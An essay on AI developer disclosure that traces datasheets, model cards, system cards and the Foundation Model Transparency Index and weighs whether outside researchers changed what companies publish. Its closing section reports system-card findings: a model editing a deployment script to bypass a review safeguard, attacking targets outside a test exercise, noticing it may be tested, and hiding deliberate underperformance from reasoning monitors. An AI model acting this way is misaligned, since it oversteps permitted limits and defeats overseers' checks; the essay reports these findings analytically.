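# Did outside researchers change what AI developers disclose? Model cards, datasheets and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

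## Developer disclosure and the claim that outsiders can shape it

Developer disclosure is the information that AI companies publish about the models they build, in any form, such as a technical paper, a web page, a table of test results or answers to a researcher's questionnaire. Since about 2018, researchers inside and outside the companies have tried to get more of it, first by writing templates for companies to fill in and later by publicly scoring companies on how much they publish. It is hard to say how well this has worked, because companies have many other reasons to publish or withhold information.

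Foundation models are large models that a company trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. They include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes a shift away from building a separate model for each task. Building a foundation model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, while adapting one can take little more than typing instructions, so a few companies build the leading models and thousands of other businesses depend on them. By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 powered a tutor at Khan Academy, an internal chatbot at the bank Morgan Stanley and a system for preserving the Icelandic language. Here, "developer" means the company that trains and releases the model. Khan Academy is a customer and has to rely largely on OpenAI for what it knows about GPT-4.

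Training details cover the data a developer used to build its model, where that data came from, who labelled it and what they earned, the computing power and energy used in training, and the methods and cost. Researchers often call these details "upstream", to distinguish them from the model itself and its "downstream" use.

Openness is separate from disclosure. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. Open developers let the public download the weights, while closed developers keep them and sell access through a programming interface, or API. A developer can publish weights, which lets outsiders run, test and modify the model, without disclosing what data went into it or who uses it.

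A company can release a model's weights and still disclose little about the model. The Chinese company Alibaba released the weights of Qwen 3 but earned only 26 points out of 100 in the 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which publicly scores developers on what they disclose (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Alibaba received credit for disclosing the size of its training data, but got one of nine points on computing power and none on risks (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

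Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, offers its Palmyra X5 model only through an API, but it disclosed details of the model's training in its answers for Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*. These include the compute for the final training run (1.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations), the amount of text (about 4 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the mix of languages (82% English). Writer did not name its public datasets or the suppliers of its licensed data.

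Writer's figures also show that disclosure can let readers notice a mismatch without settling which figure is right. The company put its total compute, including experiments, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the final run about 4% of the total. Wan and colleagues read its cost figures as putting about 80% of the money into that run. Either the experiments were extraordinarily cheap for the compute they used, or somebody has misread or misstated a number.

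Open developers tend to disclose more. The five open-weight companies in the 2025 Index scored higher on average than the eight closed ones, although three of the five (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) ranked in the bottom half. A public consortium in Switzerland has gone further, releasing a model's weights, data and training code together. This is rare. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

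### The documents and the people who write them

Four kinds of document recur in the history of AI disclosure. A datasheet is a standard set of questions that a dataset's makers answer about it. A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, test results and limits. A system card is a developer's report on the safety testing and safeguards of a system it has released. A transparency index is a public score that researchers compute by adding up many checks on what a company has disclosed.

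Anyone can write a template or a scoring sheet, but only the developer has most of the information needed to fill it in. So it matters who proposed each instrument and in what sense they were outsiders.

Some authors do not work for an AI developer. The team that launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023 came from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and most of its advisory board are university professors. But Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the 2023 and 2025 editions, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the 2025 paper, the team had finalized its scores before then, he took no part in the project afterwards, and a co-author independently reviewed his contributions.

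Other authors work for the developer whose product they describe, as with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) and its accompanying system card. They know the most about the product, but they publish what their employer allows.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card. Eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses and one gave a University of Toronto address. They were proposing a practice for the whole field, but most of them worked for a company that builds and sells AI. How much credit outsiders can take for the model card depends a good deal on whether a mostly Google team counts as outsiders.

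### Why it matters who sets the norm

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says that limited disclosure hurts businesses deciding whether a model is safe to build on, academics who use it in research, policymakers, and consumers who want redress for a harm. If so, that is reason enough to ask what makes companies disclose more.

Some AI companies defend building frontier models (the most capable models of the day) partly by arguing that only those who build them can set safety norms for them. They reason that someone has to try out a norm on a real system, and that rivals and governments pay attention to companies with such systems. If this is right, a researcher who wants safer AI should work for a leading developer, and critics elsewhere are mostly wasting their time.

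Disclosure is an awkward case for the argument that only frontier developers can shape norms, because people who build no frontier models claim to have influenced it. If they are right, the argument is wrong about at least one kind of norm. But asking a company to publish a number is a much smaller request than asking it to delay a release, so success with the first would be little evidence that outsiders could achieve the second. If the outsiders failed, the cause might be the tools they used rather than a general inability to shape norms, since a score puts fairly little pressure on a company.

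The Index scores disclosure rather than conduct, so a developer that admits to paying its data workers less than a living wage still gets the point for the admission. Bommasani described disclosure as a first step, and the role of researchers as "enabling other actors with greater teeth", such as regulators and lawmakers. The Index team therefore claims that it can influence companies directly, when they dislike a poor score, and indirectly, through people with the power to compel them.

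### GPT-4 and the refusal to give training details

This history usually starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. In its technical report, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language. The company had trained it to predict the next token in a document, using publicly available and licensed data, and had then tuned it with human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size or architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of models at this scale.

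OpenAI's charts also omit how much compute it used. The company reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of prediction error, from smaller models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The chart showing this sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can compare the models' compute but can't work out how much any of them used.

OpenAI was forthcoming on other matters. It published scores on dozens of human exams, and disclosed that it had left one benchmark out of its results because parts of it had accidentally ended up in the training data. The system card covered risks including disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of dangerous weapons, along with the steps OpenAI had taken against them. The company also said it planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against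 the scientific value of transparency. OpenAI would still make that judgment itself, and apparently choose the advisers.

OpenAI did not clearly break the templates that researchers had written, because it refused to disclose information that the model card template had treated as optional. Mitchell and colleagues had said in 2018 that a model card should not force a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and that information about training data might be impossible to provide in practice.

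Bommasani and colleagues used OpenAI's refusal as a main example for the Index. They quoted it near the start of their 2023 paper and answered that a company's worries about its market position, or about danger to society, do not cancel the risks it openly acknowledges. They first gave GPT-4 every available point on capabilities but only 14% of the points on compute, the same split as in OpenAI's report. Two years later, under revised criteria, OpenAI's o3 model scored 80% on safety mitigations and zero on each of compute, training data properties and basic information about the model.

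### The outsiders' case, and the rival account

Spelled out, the case that outsiders shaped disclosure needs four premises.

1. Outsiders defined what developers should disclose.
2. Disclosure then rose.
3. It rose because of the outsiders' work.
4. The gain lasted, and it covered what matters.

It can be hard to tell who defined the content of disclosures, as the model card shows. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023), the Index team's short introduction to the project, describes the Index's 100 criteria as a synthesis of earlier efforts, including model cards and datasheets. If the content came partly from insiders, that would weaken the case for outside influence but not defeat it, since outsiders can press companies to do something that insiders thought of first.

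The average Index score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. These averages don't show on their own whether companies disclosed more, because the list of companies changed each time and the criteria changed for the 2025 edition.

The claim that outsiders can shape disclosure depends mostly on its causal premise, that part of the rise in disclosure would not have happened without the outside work. Wan and colleagues rest their case mainly on the 2024 edition of the Index, when the team asked companies to submit reports on themselves and the companies included information that had not been public before. This is much better evidence than a rise in scores after the Index appeared, but it doesn't show what the same companies would have published anyway, a bit later or somewhere else.

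The phrase "what matters" in the last premise involves a value judgement. Wan and colleagues stress training data, compute, and how people use the models after release, which are also the areas where they find companies most opaque. Someone who worries mainly about dangerous capabilities might put safety tests first, and would then judge the same record more favourably. If the gains were brief or confined to minor items, outsiders would still have had an effect, but a smaller one than they hoped for.

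The rival account is that developers disclosed for their own reasons, publishing what helps them sell, what protects them in court and what the law requires, and withholding what would help a competitor or a plaintiff. Much of the 2025 Index fits this account. Twelve of thirteen companies published evaluations of what their models can do, which also serve as advertising. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results along with the model, and Wan and colleagues note that reporting risks could invite lawsuits. All thirteen published their terms of use, which help a company defend itself. Copyright litigation gives developers a reason to say little about training data, and their heavy investment in computing gives them a reason to say little about that too.

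The timing also gives the rival account some support. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card seven months before the first edition of the Index, so an Index score can't have prompted it. Mitchell and colleagues themselves suggested in 2018 that companies might fill in model cards out of self-interest, because the cards help potential users choose between models.

The outsiders' documents could be useful even if the rival view is right. Companies may well borrow a researcher's headings for a report they had already decided to write, or use the Index as a convenient place to publish what they were ready to publish anyway. In that case the researchers influenced the format but had little effect on the decision to publish.

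Both accounts can be partly true. Wan and colleagues suspect that the biggest American developers want to avoid ranking conspicuously low but see no gain in ranking high, which would explain why five of them finished in the middle of the 2025 table. If so, these companies are acting in their own interest, but in response to a ranking that outsiders created.

The accounts differ on which disclosures to expect and when. If researchers caused the disclosures, companies should have published the specific items researchers asked for, soon after the request, including items with no commercial benefit. Commercial motives would not easily explain why a developer started publishing what it pays its data workers right after academics asked about it, but they could explain another page of benchmark results.

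## Datasheets and model cards

In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, several groups of researchers proposed what AI developers should publish. They mostly had narrower systems in mind, such as programs that recognise faces or screen job applicants. Two of their templates, the datasheet and the model card, have lasted, at least in name.

### Questions about a dataset

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took its idea from electronics, where manufacturers publish a datasheet for every component, even a simple capacitor. The datasheet gives the component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so that an engineer can tell whether it will work in a particular circuit. Machine-learning datasets had no standard equivalent, although a flaw in the data can affect everything built on it. The paper's examples include a study of three commercial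 programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men, but their error rates on darker-skinned women were as high as 33%.

The January 2020 version of the datasheet has more than fifty questions, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset.

| Group | What the dataset's creators have to explain |
| --- | --- |
| Motivation | Why they made it, on whose behalf, and who paid |
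| Composition | What each record represents, how many there are, known errors, and whether the data identifies people or reveals things like their health or religion |
| Collection process | How they got the data, what they paid the people who gathered it, and whether the people in it knew, consented and could withdraw |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed or changed, and whether they kept the raw data |
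| Uses | What people have used it for, and what nobody should use it for |
| Distribution | Who will get copies, and under what licence |
| Maintenance | Who looks after it, corrects errors and deletes old personal data |

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, because a question about consent is much more useful while the creators can still ask for it. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and opposed automating the process, because creators could then complete the form without thinking about it.

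### Results broken down by group

Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card as a companion to the datasheet, one or two pages long. A card has nine sections. It opens with basic details of the model (who developed it, when, what type of model it is, its licence) and its intended uses, including uses the developer considers out of scope, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. Four sections concern testing:

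- the factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or skin type, the camera or the lighting
- the metrics, and why the developer chose them
- the data used for the tests
- the results

The original model card was largely a test report, though three of its sections cover training data, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The results section was meant to break performance down by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. If only 5% of the people in a test set are over 60, a face-recognition program can fail on most of them and still have high average accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not be discriminating because it hired many women as secretaries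 and many Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men.

Developers should also report each kind of error separately, since people disagree about which is worse. Someone running a surveillance system may worry most about missed faces, while the people under surveillance have more reason to worry about false matches.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards to show how this works. One covers a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. When it detected a smile, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The other covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a real product that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Version 1 performed badly on test comments containing words such as "lesbian" and "gay", as some users had already found, and version 5 did far better. Mitchell and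 colleagues suggest that a card at each launch might have helped the team find such problems earlier.

The same card describes the training data as proprietary and adds only that it includes comments from sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, labelled by crowdworkers. One of the two original model cards was open about the product's test results but fairly brief about its data, much like OpenAI's GPT-4 report five years later.

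### An invented example

Suppose a small company sells a program that flags toxic comments for forum moderators. The company trained it on 18,000 comments from a cycling forum and tested it on another 2,000. The company could fill in its datasheet and model card in either of these ways.

| Item | Useful entry | Empty entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datasheet: source | 20,000 English comments from one cycling forum, 2019–2021 | A large set of real online comments |
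| Datasheet: labelling | Three contractors in Ireland read each comment, at €16 an hour, and disagreed about 18% of them | Our expert annotators labelled the data |
| Datasheet: known problems | 40% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic, against 10% of all comments | We take data quality seriously |
| Model card: intended use | Sorting comments for human moderators to read; unsuitable for automatic deletion | Keeping online communities safe |
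| Model card: results | Misses 20% of toxic comments; wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones, but 30% (18 of 60) of harmless ones that mention gay or lesbian people | 94% accurate |
| Model card: training data | See the datasheet | Proprietary |

Both versions describe the same program, and none of the empty entries is false. The 94% is the share of the 2,000 test comments that the program classified correctly. But someone who runs a support forum for gay teenagers would learn from the useful card that the program is likely to flag a large share of harmless posts. They would also learn that this share is uncertain, because the test included only 60 such comments and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 43%.

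The datasheet also suggests a cause. In the training data, comments that mention gay or lesbian people are toxic four times as often as comments in general, so the program has probably learned to treat those words as a sign of toxicity. The company could try adding harmless comments that contain them. Readers couldn't work this out from the empty version, but a researcher who only checked whether each section contained text would give both versions full marks.

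### Who wrote the templates

People employed by AI developers helped write the best-known disclosure templates. This makes it hard to argue that outsiders defined what those templates ask developers to disclose, and the case for outside influence depends on that premise.

All seven people who wrote the datasheets paper had a Microsoft affiliation at some point in the project. Four gave Microsoft Research addresses, two of them alongside posts elsewhere. The other three had been at Microsoft during much of the research, according to a footnote, but had since moved: Gebru to Google, and the other two to Georgia Tech and Cornell. Gebru also co-wrote the model card paper while at Google.

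In *FactSheets*, Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018) at IBM proposed a third template, for documenting a finished AI service that may combine several models. A service that translates speech, for example, might use one model to transcribe the words, another to translate them and a third to read out the result. They argued that documenting each dataset and model separately isn't enough, because safe components can add up to an unsafe system. They based the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a company itself states that its product meets a standard, and they wanted it to be voluntary at first.

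Arnold and colleagues thought suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, since a supplier may choose whatever makes its service look good. This was stricter than the model card proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, which lets developers make those choices as long as they explain them.

Academics wrote one of the parallel proposals. In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington proposed "data statements" for datasets of human language. Gebru and colleagues credit them with the point that it may be worth recording the native language of the people who labelled the data. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to appear in most publications on language technology, including papers that only used an existing dataset.

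Companies also influenced the content of the datasheet during testing. Gebru and colleagues gave their draft questions to product teams at two large American technology companies, and found that the teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section. The researchers therefore moved those questions into the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, they also stopped asking directly whether a dataset complied with regulations, and instead asked for facts from which a reader could judge. These changes probably got more answers out of companies, but they also meant that companies did not have to state in writing whether they were obeying the law.

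Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets came mostly from research staff at companies that build AI. These researchers fit the term "outside researchers" better if it means people who can't decide what a company publishes. Their papers don't report that any employer had committed to filling in the templates across its products. By January 2020, nearly two years after the first draft of the datasheet paper, Microsoft, Google and IBM had begun to pilot datasheets internally, and Google had released a shorter "data card" with one of its image datasets. The researchers still had to persuade their own colleagues to make the disclosures they had proposed.

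### Which sections people fill in

The best evidence on uptake comes from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists share models. The site encourages uploaders to write a model card, the page of text that accompanies a model's files, and supplies a template. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers every model on the site on 1 October 2022. Of the 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

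The average card was only 191 words long. Liang and colleagues checked what the cards covered by searching their headings and text for keywords associated with each recommended section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

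These measures are generous in that they count a section as filled in however little it contains. Liang and colleagues used software to sort the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, and found actual results in only 26.9% of those sections. That would be about 4% of all cards, although this kind of sorting is imprecise and may have missed some. The results that did appear tended to be averages over a whole test set. Breakdowns by group, the main reason for inventing the model card, seem to have been rare.

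Popular models had much better cards, but most were still incomplete. According to the journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (2024), only 20% of the 100 most downloaded models had cards with every recommended section. Organisations followed the template more closely than individuals did.

Limitations sections were also becoming less common. After adjusting for model type, the share of cards with one fell by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section rose by about 0.2 points. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so some of the decline may come from new, casual uploaders rather than established developers dropping these sections.

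Environmental impact sections were still very rare but becoming slightly more common, mostly because of software. About 85% of them came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically, including an estimate of carbon emissions. Gebru and colleagues had opposed this sort of automation for datasheets. Here it seems to have produced most of the disclosure, so their rule has a real drawback when developers would otherwise leave the section blank.

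Newer studies are much smaller. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards of varied types. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, and about 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why the model produces its outputs. The figure for evaluation is far above the 15.4% that Liang and colleagues found, but this isn't good evidence of improvement, because their study covered every card on the site and used different categories.

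*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compares only ten model cards with published guidelines on AI ethics. Its researchers drew five at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised and five from those of the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, so the sample leans towards well-documented or popular models. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML* covers all 7,433 dataset cards on the site.

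### Does a better card bring more users?

Mitchell and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that developers might write model cards out of self-interest. Liang and colleagues tested a similar idea. They picked 42 models from 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the paper's authors, a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research, wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the average length was just under 600 words.

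The researchers added the cards in two batches, to 26 models in the week of 7 November 2022 and to 16 more a week later. As a comparison group, they used 92 other models that met the same conditions and left their cards unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, measuring each model against its own earlier average so that the most popular models wouldn't dominate. They then subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the models with new cards, so that a general rise or fall in traffic wouldn't look like an effect of the cards.

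In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison group, so the new model cards had no detectable effect. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

Liang and colleagues suggest that American Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, and the three weeks after the second batch should have included it too. With groups this small, chance is at least as likely an explanation. The preprint's abstract describes a moderate association between adding cards and downloads. The journal version's abstract doesn't mention the experiment, which appears in the supplementary material.

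So the whole positive result rests on 16 models over three weeks. If it held up, it would support the view that companies document their models for their own reasons, since a developer who gains users by writing a card needs no pressure from academics. It would be weaker evidence about the largest companies, whose models people already know. It also wouldn't show which parts of a card attract users. Clear instructions might attract as many as an honest list of limitations.

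### Model cards without the basic facts

The label "model card" is now common among large developers too. Google, for instance, keeps a public collection of model cards. But a document with that name, or a technical report, may not contain the facts in the first section of the 2018 template.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, checks whether developers disclose the basic information readers should expect about a model, such as its size and architecture. It cites Mitchell and colleagues' model card paper among the documentation standards behind this check. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information. Google's zero is the most awkward for the model card template, since most of its authors worked at Google when they wrote it.

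A company that scored zero here may still have published some information. One of the criteria in this group is whether the developer has disclosed *all* basic model properties, so a company that says what its model accepts as input but keeps its size secret would fail it. The six companies' models are also more commercially valuable than a smile detector, and competitors would most like to know their size and architecture.

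The companies do no better on training data and the other inputs to a model, which are worth up to 34 points in the Index. Midjourney and Mistral scored zero, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic scored three at most. These criteria include counterparts to the datasheet questions about where data came from, who labelled it and what the labellers earned, which these five companies mostly do not answer.

As with OpenAI's GPT-4 report, none of this necessarily breaks the 2018 rules, which treated such details as optional. A company with proprietary training data can publish a model card that gives only basic facts about the data, such as how it is distributed over groups of people. Large developers now also report much of their safety testing in system cards, a longer descendant of the model card, so the model card itself covers less.

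Even a partial standard arguably sets a minimum for disclosure. A company that publishes a thin model card still commits itself to some statements about intended use and limits, which customers or journalists can check. The template also makes omissions visible. Liang and colleagues could count missing limitations sections only because there was an agreed place for them, and the Index team used the same standards to decide what to look for. The most downloaded models also have better cards, which fits this defence, although their developers may simply be more careful.

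I find the second half of that defence stronger than the first.

The templates helped people notice what was missing, but they did not set a minimum standard, because nothing in a model card stops a company from disclosing less. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on its creator's honesty, and that cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They recommended using cards alongside other tools, such as third-party audits.

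Arnold and colleagues drew a similar lesson from other industries. Some let companies describe their own products voluntarily, some require the information by law, and some also require an independent body to check it. American children's products, for example, must be tested by an approved laboratory. Arnold and colleagues expected the strictest arrangements in mature industries, where people are confident that the requirements track safety, and warned that imposing outside checks too early could stifle a new industry. That was a reasonable argument for starting with voluntary forms in 2018, but it is a weaker reason for letting the largest developers omit the size of their models seven years later.

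## System cards and safety reports

A company that keeps a model's size secret may still publish a book-length account of how it tested the model, usually in a system card. A system card covers the trained model and the rest of the product, including the filters that block certain requests, the rules about who may use it, and the people and software that watch for abuse.

The difference between a model card and a system card matters most when a developer releases one model as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has more safeguards than Mythos. The additional safeguards prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help a researcher or an attacker. A card that described only the underlying model would report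 the same test results for both products, although an attacker would probably get more help from Mythos.

### From Instagram's feed to GPT-4

OpenAI adopted the model card early, about a year after Mitchell and colleagues' paper appeared. In November 2019 it released the largest version of GPT-2, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, with a model card that it said was based on the paper. The card used findings from the company's tests of GPT-2 for gender, racial and religious bias. Mitchell and colleagues listed no OpenAI affiliation, so the company was using a template that its own staff had not written.

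The term "system card" comes from Meta. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed a document giving an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses people's data. They wrote that datasheets, FactSheets and model cards had begun this kind of documentation.

Meta published its first system card the same week, for the software that orders the posts in an Instagram user's feed. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta said it wanted more than model cards because the same kind of image classifier might help one system remove harmful posts and help another recommend posts. Users therefore learn little about what happens to them from a description of the classifier. Instagram's staff built the system card on model cards they had already written for their own models.

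Meta meant this first system card to explain a product to ordinary users as well as experts, and its announcement presented the card as a guide to how the ranking works rather than as a report on safety tests. The company worried that too much detail would help people reverse-engineer its systems.

Several things could have pushed Meta to publish. The company credited advice from experts in the United States and abroad, who had stressed how a model's outputs affect people in the wider product. A press report reprinted by Machine Learning Times instead described the card as the latest move after months of regulatory scrutiny of Meta's algorithms. By the time Meta announced 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram in June 2023, users had also been complaining for a year that Instagram was filling their feeds with posts from accounts they didn't follow. Kylie Jenner shared a petition against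 the change, according to Fortune (2023). Outside researchers provided a model for the document, but Meta also had its own reasons to publish one.

OpenAI's first document of this type accompanied a preview of its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022. It was titled "Risks and Limitations", but the file was named "system-card", and OpenAI later linked to it as a system card. OpenAI was also changing how it released models. It had offered its earlier language model, GPT-3, to selected businesses while scholars were still testing it for bias. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, in 2021 whether this made sense, and she replied that perhaps it should change for future models. OpenAI first gave DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users, then opened a wider beta in July 2022. The timing suggests that outside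 criticism may have had an effect, but Agarwal's answer was noncommittal and OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful with a program that makes realistic pictures.

OpenAI published its *GPT-4 System Card* in March 2023. A footnote to the introduction states that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards", and cites Mitchell and colleagues' paper, Meta's announcement and OpenAI's own DALL·E 2 document. OpenAI repeated the footnote in its *GPTV System Card* (2023), on GPT-4's ability to interpret images, and in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

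Apart from that footnote, the GPT-4 card looks little like the 2018 template. One main part covers twelve kinds of risk, from invented facts to economic disruption. The other describes how OpenAI prepared for the release by changing the model and adding usage rules and monitoring.

In August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to try to get harmful output from the model, which developers call red teaming. More than 50 took part. OpenAI used their findings to retrain the model, then compared an early version with minimal safety measures to the version it launched. The company reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for content that OpenAI's rules forbid.

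The card included some information that a company publishing only what helps it sell would have left out. OpenAI gave examples of prompts that still got past the launched model's safeguards. It also reported that forecasters it had recruited expected a further six-month delay to reduce the risk of developers racing each other and neglecting safety. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and it released the model without the further delay.

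The card also gives a few training details that the accompanying technical report lacks, including that most of the training data was in English and that OpenAI had filtered out some erotic text. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, the Index team's May 2024 report on GPT-4, quotes the passage on filtering as evidence about harmful data and marks it as already public. It gives OpenAI no credit on the copyright status of the data.

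Anthropic called its document for Claude 2 a model card in July 2023 and had switched to "system card" by February 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company still mixes up the two names. In the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, it recorded on 6 February that it had corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page. Four days later, it referred in the same log to the "Opus 4.5 model card", a document whose title page reads "System Card". Readers therefore can't tell much about a document's contents from its name.

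### What a current card contains

The table sorts the parts of recent cards by whether they match a section of the 2018 template. The examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

| What the company reports | Example | Match in the 2018 template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data and training | GPT-6 Astra | Training data |
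| Skill at software engineering and other work | Claude Opus 4.6 | Results |
| Quality of health advice; factual errors | GPT-6 Astra | Results |
| Responses to harmful requests, with separate tests for users under 18 | GPT-6 Astra | Results, in part |
| Users' wellbeing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ethical considerations, loosely |
| Safeguards | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 | Ethical considerations, at a stretch |
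| Resistance to people trying to trick the model | GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Dangerous capabilities, such as help with chemical and biological weapons | Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| Alignment: whether the model deceives people or breaks rules to finish a task | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 | None |
| Monitorability: whether a monitor reading the model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour | GPT-6 Astra | None |

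The coverage of safeguards in system cards only loosely matches the original model card proposal. Mitchell and colleagues left room under ethical considerations for developers to describe risks and what they had done about them, but they had in mind a paragraph or so. OpenAI and Anthropic now devote whole parts of their cards to risks and safeguards.

Much of the new material exists because of rules the companies wrote for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both tie the safeguards around a model to how dangerous it is. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reported that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework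 requires stronger safeguards before a model at that level is released, so OpenAI has to describe them if it wants people to believe it followed its own rules.

In a system card, the developer therefore also argues that the release was acceptable, whereas the 2018 template was mainly for reporting results. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities do not exceed those of its most capable existing model. It reasoned similarly about Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Fable 5. It had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating every test, but the conclusion depends on the quality of the earlier assessment. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) describes how developers use evaluation results in these documents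 to support claims about a release, in a form that readers can compare and question.

OpenAI published enough detail about its tests for readers to question the Astra card on fairly specific grounds. In one test, OpenAI had Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each continue 54,218 coding tasks that employees had given to its models, starting just before the last response. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one case a user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from code that nobody had reviewed. A safeguard allowed deployments only from the main version of the code, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried again.

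OpenAI also included results from outside testers, some of them unflattering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found little misbehaviour but warned that this was not substantial evidence either way. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

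OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) condenses the findings into seven points. Four are improvements over the previous model, such as better resistance to manipulation. One is a setback, as Astra has become harder to monitor through its reasoning and can sometimes hide deliberate underperformance when testers tell it to. The other two are the cyber rating and the extra monitoring. None of the seven concerns training data, computing power or the model's size.

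The full card adds little on these subjects. In the section on data and training, OpenAI wrote that it had trained Astra on "diverse datasets" and filtered the data, partly to reduce personal information. It also described in general terms how the model learns to reason, but that section gives no figure for computing power.

OpenAI used to disclose a little more about its training data. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, from August 2024, gave a cutoff date of October 2023 and listed types of source, starting with publicly available data taken mostly from standard machine-learning datasets. It fell well short of a datasheet because it did not give the amount of data from each source. Between these two cards, OpenAI's account of its training data got shorter while its safety testing became more elaborate.

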